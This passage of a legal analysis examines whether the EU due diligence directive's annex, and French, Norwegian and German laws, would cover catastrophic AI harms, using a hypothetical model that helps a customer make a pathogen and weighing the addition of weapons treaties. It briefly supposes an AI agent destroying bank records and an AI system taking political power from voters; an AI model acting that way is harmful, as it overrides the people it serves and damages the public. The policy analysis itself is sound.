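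Opponents of the short list argued that rights are indivisible. The annex lists the right to life but not freedom of expression, though the two can depend on each other. If a government silences the doctors who first notice a new disease, more people will die of it. The objection is a good one when a company helps to silence them, because the company then endangers a listed right as well as an unlisted one. It is weaker when no listed right is at stake, because lawmakers may decide to begin with the rights that companies harm most often.

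The opponents' better argument is that the list failed to achieve its purpose. Meyer and Patz conclude on Verfassungsblog that lawmakers aimed for legal certainty but produced a complicated test. Amnesty International and its partners add that a longer list can be clearer than a short one. For example, a mining company learns more about its duties from a declaration written for indigenous peoples than from a covenant that never mentions them.

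A list also goes out of date. In June 2022, four months after the Commission published its proposal, the International Labour Organization declared two more of its conventions fundamental, both on safety at work. Parliament voted to add them, but the 2024 directive still lists only the eight earlier fundamental conventions and leaves the Commission to add the two new ones once every member state has ratified them. The annex fell behind even on workplace safety, which everyone involved knew well, so it was bound to fall behind on AI.

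### France's general words

France's Law No. 2017-399, the duty of vigilance law, has no annex. It requires the largest French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to "human rights and fundamental freedoms", to people's health and safety, and to the environment. The plan must cover harm caused by the company, the companies it controls, and subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established commercial relationship. It must include a risk map, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a way for people to report concerns, and a system for checking whether the measures work.

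As parliament passed it, the law also allowed courts to fine a company up to EUR 10 million for failing to comply, and up to EUR 30 million if the failure led to damage. Before it came into force, opponents referred it to the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation. The judges struck out the fines on 23 March 2017 (decision 2017-750 DC). The French constitution requires lawmakers to define a punishable offence in clear and precise terms, and the judges did not think this law did so. They objected to the generality of "reasonable" vigilance measures, the broad and indeterminate reference to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and the wide range of companies and activities it covered.

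The judges upheld the rest of the law. A court can still order a company to comply, impose a penalty for each day of delay, and award damages to people harmed by the company's failure. The law's general wording was therefore too vague to justify a punishment but clear enough to support an order. That makes sense, because a company that receives an order learns exactly what it has to do before it pays anything.

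The ruling supports EU lawmakers' choice of a list, though it does not bind them. The fines it rejected were also small compared with the directive's.

But EU law does not always demand this much precision. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for abusing a dominant market position, an offence that the treaties define in one sentence and illustrate with four examples. Companies have managed under that short definition for decades, partly because hundreds of decisions and judgments have explained it. No authority or court has yet explained what an AI developer owes the public under the directive.

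French courts have been slow to supply such explanations. The first judgment on the substance of a vigilance plan came in December 2023, more than six years after the law was passed. The trade union SUD PTT had sued La Poste, the state-owned postal group, after concerns about undocumented workers at its parcel subcontractors. The Paris court found the company's risk map too general to show which dangers were serious or what to do about them. It ordered La Poste to produce a map that identified, analysed and ranked the risks, to assess subcontractors against that map, to consult the unions about its alert system, and to publish real monitoring. The court refused to choose particular measures for the company. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on 17 June 2025.

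Under the same reasoning, an AI developer could not satisfy a court by writing that its models "may be misused". It would have to say that a particular model could help someone make a pathogen, and explain how serious the danger was and how it planned to reduce it. But the judges refused to choose measures, which suggests that they would hesitate to order the developer to withhold the model. La Poste's case concerned the quality of a document, and a developer could write an excellent plan and still make a dangerous decision.

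Other French cases have gone beyond the document. In June 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed climate claims against TotalEnergies to proceed, two years before the Paris ruling on its customers' emissions. The French law never mentions climate change, but the judges could apply it to climate because it covers the "environment". Part II of the directive lists no climate treaty. The French law doesn't mention AI either, and the main attraction of general words is that they could cover AI in the same way.

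### Norway, Germany and the international standards

Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, falls between a list and an open standard. It defines fundamental human rights as internationally recognised rights laid down "among other places" in the two covenants and the basic labour conventions. Companies can start with the named treaties, and authorities can also rely on rights found elsewhere. The act does not cover environmental damage as such.

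Norway, like France, does not fine companies for misjudging what the law's general wording requires. Its Consumer Authority can order a company to comply and penalize it for disobeying, but it reserves ordinary fines for repeated breaches of easily defined duties, such as publishing an account of due diligence or answering questions from the public. Unlike the directive, Norwegian law lets anyone write to a company and ask how it deals with its effects on human rights, and the company normally has three weeks to reply. A journalist could use this right to ask a developer what it knows about biological misuse, although the developer could withhold trade secrets.

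Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act is the closest to the directive. It lists specific risks, such as child labour, forced labour and unsafe workplaces, and refers to treaties in an annex. It allows fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies. It has no general entry for the right to life, but it does cover injury to life or limb by security guards whom a company fails to instruct or control. The directive's annex gives a similar case as an example, whereas the German entry is limited to security guards. Other killings have to come under the German act's catch-all, which requires obviously unlawful conduct.

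The German government wants to loosen the act before replacing it with a law implementing the directive. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would abolish companies' annual reports and limit fines to serious breaches, but did not change the definitions of harm. France may also have to revisit its law, because the directive limits how far national rules on the same subject can differ from it.

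The widest definitions are in standards that nobody can enforce in court. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, extended its *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* to technology. Companies should now carry out due diligence on how they develop, sell and license technology, and on how people use it, a step that the directive's chain of activities leaves out. The OECD has also worked on due diligence guidance for AI. But someone who thinks a developer has ignored the Guidelines can only complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and publishes its conclusions but cannot stop a release or impose a fine.

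### One attack under four laws

The table compares how the laws apply to the biological case. A developer's tests show that its model gives real help in making a pathogen, the developer releases the model without effective safeguards, and a customer uses it to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The table assumes the developer is large enough for each law to apply.

| Law | How it defines the harm | Do the deaths fit? | Main obstacle | Consequence for the developer |
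|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | General words: human rights, health and safety, environment | Yes | The harm must result from the developer's activities | Court order, daily penalties, damages |
| Norway | Internationally recognised rights, with treaties as examples | Yes | The developer must have caused or contributed to the harm | Order, with penalties for disobeying it |
| Germany | Specific risks and a catch-all | Only through the catch-all | Releasing the model must be obviously unlawful | Fine of up to 2% of turnover |
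| EU directive | Sixteen entries and a residual clause | Yes, under the right to life | Releasing the model must be an abuse of that right | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |

Three of the four laws easily cover the deaths. In each, the developer's best defence is that somebody else did the killing, and describing the harm more generally does not remove that defence. Norway's act also extends to harm linked to a company's products, but only through its supply chain or business partners. It defines business partners as firms that supply the company, which excludes a customer who misuses a model. For mass killing, then, how a law words the link between a company and the harm matters more than whether it lists harms or uses a general phrase.

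France's wording helps victims the most of the three. It mentions health and safety separately from human rights, so a claimant does not have to show that the developer abused a right. People who survive the disease with permanent injuries are in the same position as the families of the dead, whereas under the directive injured adults need the residual clause.

The advantage of general words is clearer where few people die. Under the directive, people who lose their savings when an AI agent destroys bank records have no obvious right to invoke. In France, a claimant could argue that the destruction of savings seriously harms human rights, because the Declaration of 1789, part of the French constitution, protects property. The words "among other places" in Norway's law would let an authority cite the Universal Declaration, which also protects property. A court in either country could still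 reject these arguments by deciding that property is not "fundamental", or that the named treaties show which kind of right lawmakers had in mind.

"Fundamental freedoms", unlike the directive's listed rights, can also describe what voters lose when an AI system takes political power from them without hurting anyone. A claimant would still have to connect that loss with the company's activities.

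### When general words are cheaper

Legal scholars call a precise provision a rule and a general one a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic account of the choice between them, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards.

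Rules therefore cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every company has to pay for advice about what a court might say, and every court has to work out the answer. Writing a rule is worthwhile if people will use it often enough. If F is the extra cost of writing it, s is what it saves each time somebody has to apply the law, and n is the number of times this happens, the rule is cheaper when

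n × s > F

If it costs EUR 5 million to study a danger and agree on a rule, and the rule saves EUR 50,000 in legal work each time a company applies it, the rule pays for itself after 100 uses. The directive covers about 2,900 companies, so if each considers child labour once a year, a rule on child labour would pay for itself within two weeks. If developers release 20 potentially dangerous AI models a year, a rule on releases would take five years to pay for itself, and by then it may describe models that nobody uses.

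This favours a standard for AI, especially because the dangers vary so much. A rule about pathogens would not help with an agent that hacks into hospitals. A standard can also require developers to act at once on new dangers they find in their own tests, long before lawmakers learn of them.

Kaplow's argument depends on how often the conduct occurs, not how often it causes harm. Catastrophes are rare, but developers frequently test and release models, and many of these decisions are similar. As more companies build such models, the effort of writing a rule on testing will be spread over more decisions. Kaplow also stressed that lawmakers can write complicated rules and courts can apply simple standards, so a list's gaps come partly from how little effort went into writing it.

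An open standard has another weakness when the harm is catastrophic. Courts normally work out what a standard requires from past cases, but a ruling made after an engineered epidemic would guide developers too late. The directive partly solves this problem because an authority can act on a potential impact, so a dispute over an unsafe release could settle the law before anybody dies. Published guidelines can also help by explaining in advance some of what a standard requires.

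A vague law can weaken protection as well as burden companies. Suppose a developer can install a safeguard for EUR 20 million, faces a fine of EUR 45 million if it does not, and considers only the money. If the law clearly covers the danger and the authority is certain to find out, the safeguard is cheaper. If the developer sees only a 30% chance that a court will agree that the law covers the danger, the expected fine falls to EUR 13.5 million, and the developer does not install the safeguard. That chance would have to exceed about 44% for the safeguard to cost less than the expected fine. A cautious company may make the opposite mistake and spend heavily on harms that no court would count, which clear notice also helps prevent.

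The directive mixes the two designs. Its annex lists "the right to life", but that phrase is very general, as is "abuse", so neither gives an AI developer much certainty. The annex works like a precise rule mainly where it leaves things out, namely property, most of the environment and the treaties on weapons. Companies facing the most serious AI risks therefore have much of the uncertainty they would have under an open standard, and the public still lacks the directive's protection against harms the list omits.

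The French and Norwegian laws suggest that lawmakers can reduce that conflict by defining the harm broadly for orders and reserving fines for named harms or for companies that disobey an order. A developer that had no warning would then have to stop but would not be fined. Stopping may still be expensive if it delays a valuable model, but an order is easier to justify than a fine for misreading a general phrase.

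### Does either design change what companies do?

There is little direct evidence on whether open standards do better than lists. The four laws also differ in the size of company they cover, their penalties and how long they have been in force, so it would be hard to tell whether their definitions of harm caused any change in companies' behaviour.

There is better evidence that general standards achieve little when they are voluntary. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission found no large-scale improvement from voluntary action, although the UN and OECD standards had been available for a decade. It cited a 2020 study which found that companies still looked mainly at risks to themselves, although the standards concern risks to other people. An EU law that only required companies to report on such matters had also changed little. However, the Commission was arguing for its own proposal.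 Its internal quality reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the supporting analysis two negative opinions, partly because they wanted more convincing evidence that companies were neglecting the problem.

A binding standard can also produce vague compliance. Years after the law took effect, La Poste, a large public company, published a risk map that judges found too general. This is only one company, but general wording in a law makes vague compliance easier, because a company can repeat the wording without saying anything about its own business.

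Companies seem to pay more attention to a danger when it is named. Amnesty International and its partners report that clothing companies began to examine sexual violence in factories more closely after OECD guidance for their industry identified it as a key risk. H&M, Gap and Levi's were among those that joined binding agreements against it. These groups are campaigners, and years of public pressure probably also contributed. They used the example to argue for a broad definition, but it supports naming particular harms just as strongly. They also expected companies to treat the rights in the annex as the important ones, despite the residual clause. If they are right, an AI developer's compliance staff will begin with the annex's sixteen entries, none of which mentions a pathogen or an AI system, and will look for biological misuse only if someone has told them it falls under the right to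 life.

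## Who can add to the list, and on what conditions?

One remedy would be to add biological weapons or AI to the annex. The European Commission can amend the annex without a new law, but only within narrow limits. Parliament and the Council can change anything in it by passing another directive. Member states may be able to add to the list in their own laws, although the directive is unclear about this. Courts can also interpret the existing entries more broadly.

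### What the Commission can change

Article 3(2) of the directive's current text lets the Commission amend the annex by a delegated act, a measure that it adopts alone but that Parliament or the Council can block.

| Point | What the Commission may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Add a reference to an article of a treaty | Every member state has ratified the treaty, and the article falls within the scope of a right, prohibition or obligation already in the annex |
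| (b) | Change a reference to a treaty the annex already cites | States have modified, replaced or abolished that treaty |
| (c) | Replace a human rights treaty in Part I, Section 2, or add one | The treaty is new, covers the same subject matter as a listed one, and every member state has ratified it |

Under point (a), the Commission can clarify existing entries but cannot create new ones. For example, the annex already prohibits torture, and every member state has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, so the Commission could add a reference to that convention's definition of torture. It could also add Article 10 of the UN's disability convention, which protects the right to life, to the annex's entry on that right. Neither change would do much about AI. But if a treaty article treated supplying the means of mass killing as a violation of the right to life, a reference to it would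 help an authority show that the developer's release of the model is an abuse, which is the hardest part of the biological case.

Point (b) is the only one that does not require ratification by every member state. If governments amended the Cartagena Protocol to cover the design of organisms on a computer as well as living organisms, the Commission could update the annex's reference to the Protocol. An AI developer would then find it much harder to argue that it had never handled an organism. But governments would first have to negotiate the amendment, and the entry would still be about harm to biodiversity.

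Point (c) has the largest effect, because the residual clause can cover every right in a treaty listed in Section 2, subject to the clause's three conditions. But point (c) applies only to human rights treaties, so the Commission cannot add an environmental treaty on a new subject. It can only cite the articles of an environmental treaty that fits an existing entry.

The words "same subject matter" could be read strictly or loosely. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers life, privacy, fair trials, voting and much else. A new treaty about any one of these subjects would qualify on a loose reading, but a strict reading would require the Commission to compare the two treaties as a whole, and few treaties would match a covenant that broad.

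### The two workplace safety conventions

Recital 32 of the 2024 text published by the Council of the EU gives one example of how the Commission might use this power. It could add the two International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions on safety at work that the annex still lacks, which are Convention 155 (1981) on occupational safety and health and Convention 187 (2006) on a framework for promoting them.

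The recital does not specify which point of Article 3(2) would apply. Point (a) fits easily, because the annex already lists the right to "safe and healthy working conditions". Point (c) is a harder fit because none of the eight ILO conventions in Section 2 is mainly about safety, so the Commission would have to rely on the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which mentions safe working conditions in one of its many articles. The Commission would also have to treat a convention from 1981 as "new". If lawmakers had point (c) in mind, they must have intended the loose reading. Either way, the subject of their example was already in the annex, so the example offers little support for adding a subject that is not there.

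Ratification has been slow even for these two conventions. Agence Europe's *16 Member States not complying with latest ILO conventions* reports that, in October 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation counted 16 member states that had not ratified one or both of them. European governments had voted four months earlier to declare the conventions fundamental. The count is now four years old and the number may well have fallen, but a single missing ratification stops the Commission from adding a convention to the list. The directive's consolidated text of March 2026 lists two amending directives and one correction, but no delegated act.

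In its guide for campaigners, FIDH urges countries that have ratified both conventions to put them in their national laws without waiting. It says that the directive "mandates" the Commission to add them to the list eventually. This is too strong, because the recital and Article 3(2) allow the Commission to add them but do not require it to, even after the last government ratifies.

### The limits on delegated acts

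Under Article 34, the Commission must consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. After adopting it, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time. The act enters into force only if neither objects within two months, and either can extend this period by another two months. They can reject the act but cannot rewrite it. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time.

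Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can object to a delegated act by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority of governments. A single government therefore can't block a delegated act, but it can prevent most additions much earlier by not ratifying the treaty concerned, since points (a) and (c) both require every member state to have ratified it.

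Article 290 also reserves the "essential elements" of a law for Parliament and the Council, so lawmakers could not have given the Commission unlimited power to amend the annex. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to lawmakers, such as giving border guards powers that could seriously interfere with people's rights. The case concerned an older form of delegated power, but the same principle applies under Article 290.

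An entry on catastrophic harm from AI would almost certainly be a political choice of this kind, because it would give companies a new duty, backed by large fines, on a subject the negotiators never discussed in the drafts of the annex. A reference that only explains what the right to life already protects would be much safer. The difficult cases are treaties that lawmakers considered and left out, such as the conventions on racial discrimination and on women. Point (a) expressly allows the Commission to cite particular articles of these treaties, but if the Commission put a whole convention back in Section 2, a company could reasonably object that the Commission was reversing the lawmakers' decision.

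Companies sometimes win such arguments. In 2018 Dyson persuaded the EU's General Court to annul a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The underlying law required figures for energy consumption during use, but the Commission had based its test on an empty dust container. An AI developer would probably have to begin in a national court, because the annex affects developers only through national law, but that court could ask the Court of Justice whether the delegated act was valid.

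### New legislation and the 2031 review

Parliament and the Council do not have to follow Article 3(2) when they amend the directive themselves. They could list a treaty that only some member states have ratified, or describe a harm without citing a treaty on it. Point 15 of the annex already comes close to the second option, since it defines environmental degradation directly and refers to the two covenants only for interpretation. Lawmakers could write a similar entry on releasing an AI system that substantially helps people who want to kill on a large scale.

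Article 36 requires the Commission to report by 26 July 2031 on how well the directive is working and, "if appropriate", to include a proposal for new legislation. The report must assess whether the annex needs changing in light of international developments, and whether it should cover further harms, "in particular adverse impacts on good governance".

The directive does not define good governance. Lawmakers were probably thinking of corruption and bribery, which recital 36 of the 2024 preamble describes as factors that can underlie other harms. An entry on corruption might cover a developer that bribed an official to overlook a failed safety test. A broader entry might also help with an AI system that gradually takes decisions away from ministers and voters, a case that the rights now on the list fit badly, but it would add nothing to the biological case. However, the words "in particular"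 leave the Commission free to consider other harms, including catastrophic ones.

Two other questions in the same review may matter more for AI than the annex. The Commission must consider whether to revise the definition of the chain of activities, which now leaves out customers who use a product. It must also consider lower size thresholds and special rules for high-risk sectors, which could bring in developers that have very capable models but are now too small to be covered.

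This route is slow. The original directive took about 28 months from proposal to adoption, and Omnibus I took about 12. If the Commission made a proposal with its report in July 2031, lawmakers might adopt it between mid-2032 and late 2033. If member states then had two years to pass national laws, as under the original directive, a new entry would take effect between mid-2034 and late 2035.

The Commission does not have to wait for the review, and Omnibus I shows that lawmakers are willing to reopen the directive before its duties apply, although they did so to reduce companies' burdens. Omnibus I also removed the requirement for a separate report on financial companies, due from the Commission by July 2026, because, according to its preamble on EUR-Lex, there would not have been enough time to learn from experience. Lawmakers could drop or postpone the 2031 review in the same way. Anyone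 who asks them to add AI to the annex also risks giving others an opportunity to remove something.

### Can a member state lengthen the list?

Article 4 lists the provisions that national laws may not diverge from. In 2024 it covered only four paragraphs, on the basic duties to identify, prevent and end adverse impacts. Omnibus I extended it to Articles 6, 8 and 9, most of Articles 10 and 11, and Articles 14 to 16. Neither version lists the annex or Article 3, which defines adverse impacts.

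FIDH concludes from this omission that member states can and should go beyond the directive's list. They could add the missing treaties, drop the residual clause's conditions, or cover all internationally recognised human rights. Van Den Berghe and colleagues take the same view of the environmental entries. Both rely on recital 31 of the 2024 preamble, which says national laws may be stricter on matters such as "the definitions", even if this indirectly raises the level of protection in the articles that states may not change.

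Both analyses predate Omnibus I. Recital 38 of the amending directive says that states may still be stricter on "other aspects", but it no longer mentions definitions. It also explains that lawmakers extended Article 4 so that member states "do not go beyond that Directive". A developer would argue that adding a harm to the definition of adverse impacts changes what Article 8 requires companies to look for, and that Article 4 forbids states from doing this.

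The state could answer that when lawmakers rewrote Article 4 in 2026, they added several articles to it but not Article 3, and did not withdraw recital 31. And if every indirect effect on Article 8 counted as a divergence, a state could not lower the directive's size thresholds, because that would also make more companies look for harms. I think the state has the better argument on the wording. But the purpose of the 2026 changes favours the developer, and the Court of Justice gives a lot of weight to purpose, so a government that lengthened the list would take a real risk. The Commission could sue it for transposing the directive wrongly, or a company could raise the same objection when an authority tried to fine it.

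France could also argue that it is keeping a broad definition, not introducing one, because its general wording on human rights, health and safety dates from 2017. Under Article 1(2), the directive is not a ground for reducing the protection that national law already gave when the directive was adopted, and Article 4 is expressly without prejudice to that rule. France may also choose to narrow its definition, since Omnibus I lets governments align laws like France's with the directive.

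Even a lawful addition might not apply to the companies that matter. A company formed in the EU follows the due diligence law of the country where it has its registered office. A foreign company follows the law of the country where it has its only EU branch. If it has no branch, or branches in several countries, it follows the law of the EU country where it earns the most. An American developer whose only EU branch was in Ireland would therefore follow the Irish list, and a longer French list would not apply to it, however many French customers it had. A developer that disliked one country's list could take that into account when deciding where to open a branch.

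Most of these choices are still to come, and campaigners have turned to national parliaments after losing the argument over Omnibus I. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ECCJ publishes preliminary legal analysis of watered down CSDDD* reports the reaction of the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, a network of such groups, and calls national transposition the "crucial" phase.

### National rules for particular AI products

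A government that wants to address AI would be safer adopting a more specific rule than changing the general definition. Article 4(2) allows due diligence rules that are more specific in their objective or field, "including by regulating specific products, services or situations". Recital 38 of Omnibus I says lawmakers wanted to preserve this freedom especially for "emerging specific risks". A law requiring developers to test models for biological misuse before release, and to act on the results, would fit this description well.

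A law on due diligence for the whole AI industry would be harder to defend. Recital 38 says that states may not regulate due diligence "in an entire sector", which is hard to reconcile with its statement a few lines earlier that they may regulate "specific sectors of activity". A cautious government would therefore define its law by product and danger, such as general-purpose models that can design pathogens, rather than by industry.

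The gaps in the annex may help a government that wants to pass its own rules, because Article 4 restricts national rules only "within the field covered by this Directive". If an AI agent wipes out people's savings, the developer will say that the directive does not protect property. The more convincing that argument is, the more easily a state can say that a law on AI and financial losses is outside the directive's field, and so outside Article 4. The developer could reply that the field is corporate due diligence in general, whatever the harm.

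The AI Act is probably the greater obstacle. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act authorises them to. A national law that made developers withhold dangerous models would fairly obviously restrict marketing, even if the directive allowed it. A duty to investigate and report a danger might be easier to reconcile with the act than a duty to stop a release.

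### Changing what the existing entries mean

Courts and authorities can't add an entry, but the meaning of an entry can change without anyone amending the annex. If the UN Human Rights Committee adopted a new general comment on AI and the right to life, or decided a complaint on that subject, authorities would have a strong reason to follow its interpretation. The committee has revised its views on the right to life before, when General Comment 36 replaced two comments from the 1980s. Such a change would not require 27 ratifications or a vote in Parliament, but it would have to concern a right that the annex already covers.

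FIDH also relies on recital 33 of the 2024 preamble, under which companies "may need to consider additional standards" depending on the circumstances. The recital names the UN conventions on racial discrimination, women and disabled people, and calls for special attention to people at heightened risk. It affects how a company investigates a harm more than which harms count. A developer assessing the danger of an epidemic might have to consider that it would hit disabled people in care homes harder than others. But the epidemic would already have to be an adverse impact under an existing entry on the list, because a recital cannot add an entry.

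An authority could try to cite a treaty on a new subject as one of the "additional standards" that AI developers need to consider. The recital introduces its examples with "for instance", so the list is open. But all the examples protect vulnerable groups, and a court would probably expect any further standard to do something similar.

### A checklist for new entries

The two most obvious candidates for the annex are the treaties on weapons and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The questions below apply to any candidate, but the first four matter only for a delegated act, since lawmakers passing a new directive could disregard them.

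1. **Is it a treaty?** Governments cannot ratify a declaration, a set of principles or a UN resolution, so the Commission cannot add one.
2. **Has every member state ratified it?** A signature is not enough, and Article 3(2) does not mention ratification by the EU itself.
3. **Does it connect with something already listed?** Under point (a), one of its articles must fall within the scope of a listed right, prohibition or obligation. Under point (c), the treaty must cover the same subject matter as a human rights treaty in Section 2.
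4. **Does it leave the political choices to lawmakers?** A reference that explains an existing right is likely to survive a challenge. One that gives companies a new kind of duty is not.
5. **Does it describe something a company can do?** Some treaties identify conduct that a company can avoid, such as making products with mercury. A treaty that only tells governments to pass laws or set up institutions would be much harder for a company to follow.
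6. **Would it change the result?** In the biological case, an entry that only named the harm again would not settle whether releasing the model is an abuse, whereas one that prohibited helping someone to cause the harm might.

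## Could weapons treaties be added?

The directive's annex lists treaties on mercury, wetlands and pollution from ships, but none on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the obvious addition for the biological case. The other candidates are the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

### What the missing instruments forbid

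The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. Article III forbids them to pass such weapons on or to help others obtain them. Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory.

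The CWC of 1993 bans chemical weapons in a similar way. Toxins such as ricin come under both conventions. Under the NPT of 1968, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone, and all other members promise not to make or receive them. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is mainly about terrorists. It obliges every UN member to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass laws against seeking such weapons or helping others get them.

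All four treaties bind states, which must pass laws that bind companies and individuals. A developer that deliberately helped a customer make a pathogen would therefore be committing a crime in any member state that had implemented the BWC. The harder case for the directive is a developer that does not intend to help but releases a model it knows could help someone make a pathogen.

### Why the annex leaves them out

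The drafters based the annex on human rights and environmental law, which do not include disarmament treaties. The institutions' drafts contain no sign that anyone proposed adding one and was turned down.

The nearest thing to a weapons entry was international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how people may fight wars. In their 2023 recommendations, Amnesty International and its partners asked for Section 2 to include it. They argued that it binds companies whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict, and that the UN Guiding Principles already expect companies to respect it. Parliament's legal affairs committee had voted to add the Geneva Conventions, but the final annex omits them. They appear only in recital 42 of the text published by the Council of the EU, under which companies should adapt their due diligence in conflict areas "in a manner that is consistent with international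 humanitarian law".

The annex's omission of humanitarian law matters little for the biological case, because that law applies only in armed conflict and normally doesn't cover a terrorist attack in peacetime. It matters more for a developer that sells a system for choosing targets to an army at war. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee partly fills this gap by treating attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and other breaches of humanitarian law that endanger civilians as also violating Article 6. An authority could therefore still use humanitarian law to interpret the right to life.

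### Export controls

The directive mentions weapons in one place, where it excludes authorised exports of weapons and "dual-use" items (those with civilian and military uses) from the chain of activities. Recital 25 explains that Regulation (EU) 2021/821 already governs dual-use exports.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025), which explains how the directive applies to the defence industry, confirms that despite the exclusion, defence companies must examine their own operations and their suppliers like any other company. An arms manufacturer therefore can't use an export licence to avoid due diligence on its own factory. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a licence would still have to examine its own decision to release a model.

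Most AI developers probably need no such licence. The dual-use regulation mainly covers items on a control list. When the Commission updated that list in autumn 2025, it added quantum computers and some advanced chips, but the list still had no entry for AI models or their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The EU revises the list roughly once a year, so it may add one before the directive's duties apply. The United States adopted a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but announced four months later that it would withdraw the rule.

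Two other parts of the regulation could still apply to a developer. The list covers some technical information needed to produce dangerous pathogens, so a model's answer might count as controlled technology if the information is not already public. Article 4 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that knows an item is intended for this purpose must report it. These rules are better suited to a suspicious order for laboratory equipment than to a model with millions of users.

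Export control hardly regulates dangerous models for now, so it is a poor reason for leaving them out of the directive. If the EU added model weights to the export control list, a foreign firm that distributed copies on the developer's behalf would fall outside the directive's chain of activities once a government approved the export. The public would then depend on how well licensing officials had assessed that export.

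### Have all member states ratified them?

The Commission can add a reference only to a treaty that every member state has ratified. It states in its notice that all 27 have ratified the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that all are parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). France joined the BWC and the NPT by accession, the usual route for a state that did not sign a treaty at the start. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, so the difference is unlikely to matter to a court.

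Resolution 1540 fails this condition. The Security Council adopted it under powers that bind every UN member, so governments neither had to ratify it nor could. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants to cover AI misuse, because the resolution is the only one of the four written mainly about non-state actors.

| Instrument | Who must not receive the weapons | Who must not be helped to get them | Have all member states ratified it? |
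|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article III | Anyone | States, groups of states, international organisations | Yes |
| CWC, Article I | Anyone | Anyone | Yes |
| NPT, Article I | Anyone | States without nuclear weapons | Yes, but in the EU this article binds only France |
| Resolution 1540 | Non-state actors | Non-state actors | No, because it is not a treaty |

The three treaties would also have to meet one of the Commission's other conditions. They can't be added to Section 2 of the annex, which is reserved for human rights treaties, and they would be hard to call "new" because they date from 1968, 1972 and 1993. The Commission would therefore have to cite particular articles and show that they fall "within the scope" of a right already on the list, and the only realistic choice is the right to life.

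### Is a ban on biological weapons within the scope of the right to life?

The best argument that weapons treaties could be added comes from paragraph 66 of General Comment 36, where the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "is incompatible with respect for the right to life". It added that states must not develop, produce, sell or transfer such weapons, and must keep them out of the hands of non-state actors. A footnote cites the BWC, the CWC and the NPT. The annex already ties the right to life to Article 6(1) of the ICCPR, so the Commission could say it was only copying a link the committee had made.

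The words "weapons of mass destruction" in paragraph 66 plainly include biological weapons, though a company might argue that the passage is really about nuclear weapons, which it singles out. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had lobbied for the passage. InDepthNews reports that the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA) and its Swiss affiliate asked the UN Human Rights Committee to condemn these weapons, affirm a duty of complete nuclear disarmament and provide for reparation to victims. Paragraph 66, as reproduced by IALANA (2019), covers all three subjects, though on disarmament it refers only to states' duty to negotiate in good faith. But according to the committee's record of a drafting session, one member, Ms. Pazartzis, observed that the first sentence of the draft clearly covered weapons other than nuclear ones and needed no further examples.

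In the same record, the chair reminded members that the general comment was about the right to life and "was not on weapons of mass destruction". A company would quote this remark, but it does not prove much, because the chair was trying to keep the text from covering every related subject and the committee kept the passage on weapons anyway.

A better objection is that the weapons treaties forbid some things that threaten nobody's life. A state breaks the BWC by keeping a flask of a weaponised pathogen in a freezer, even if the flask never leaves the building. The BWC also covers diseases that kill only crops or cattle. The committee wrote that states must meet these duties "in accordance with their international obligations", which suggests that the duties come from the weapons treaties and that Article 6 only supports them.

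The objection is also constitutional. If any treaty that saves lives falls within the scope of the right to life, the Commission could add treaties on road traffic, tobacco or air safety to the annex, and its limited power to amend the annex would become almost unlimited. A court that wanted to leave political choices to Parliament and the Council would look for a stricter test.

One such test is whether the article describes a way of taking life that the committee has condemned under Article 6. Biological weapons would pass this test, unlike road traffic. But the result may differ between Articles III and IV of the BWC, because companies have to respect the right to life, while only states have to protect people from others. Article III's rule on transfers covers a state's own conduct, and a company can also refrain from handing over a weapon. Article IV requires a government to stop other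 people from making weapons, which is a duty to protect. A company can't pass laws or police a territory, so a reference to Article IV would give it no duty it could carry out.

The Commission could probably defend a reference to Article III of the BWC, or to the equivalent words in Article I of the CWC. A reference to Article IV of the BWC would be much easier to attack.

### What would an entry add?

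A reference to the BWC would at least show companies that biological weapons are on the list. Compliance staff who start from the annex would then ask their colleagues whether the company's models could help anyone make them. In the earlier example, a developer did not install a EUR 20 million safeguard because it saw only a 30% chance that a court would apply the law to the danger. If the reference raised that chance to 50%, the expected fine would rise from EUR 13.5 million to EUR 22.5 million, and the safeguard would be cheaper.

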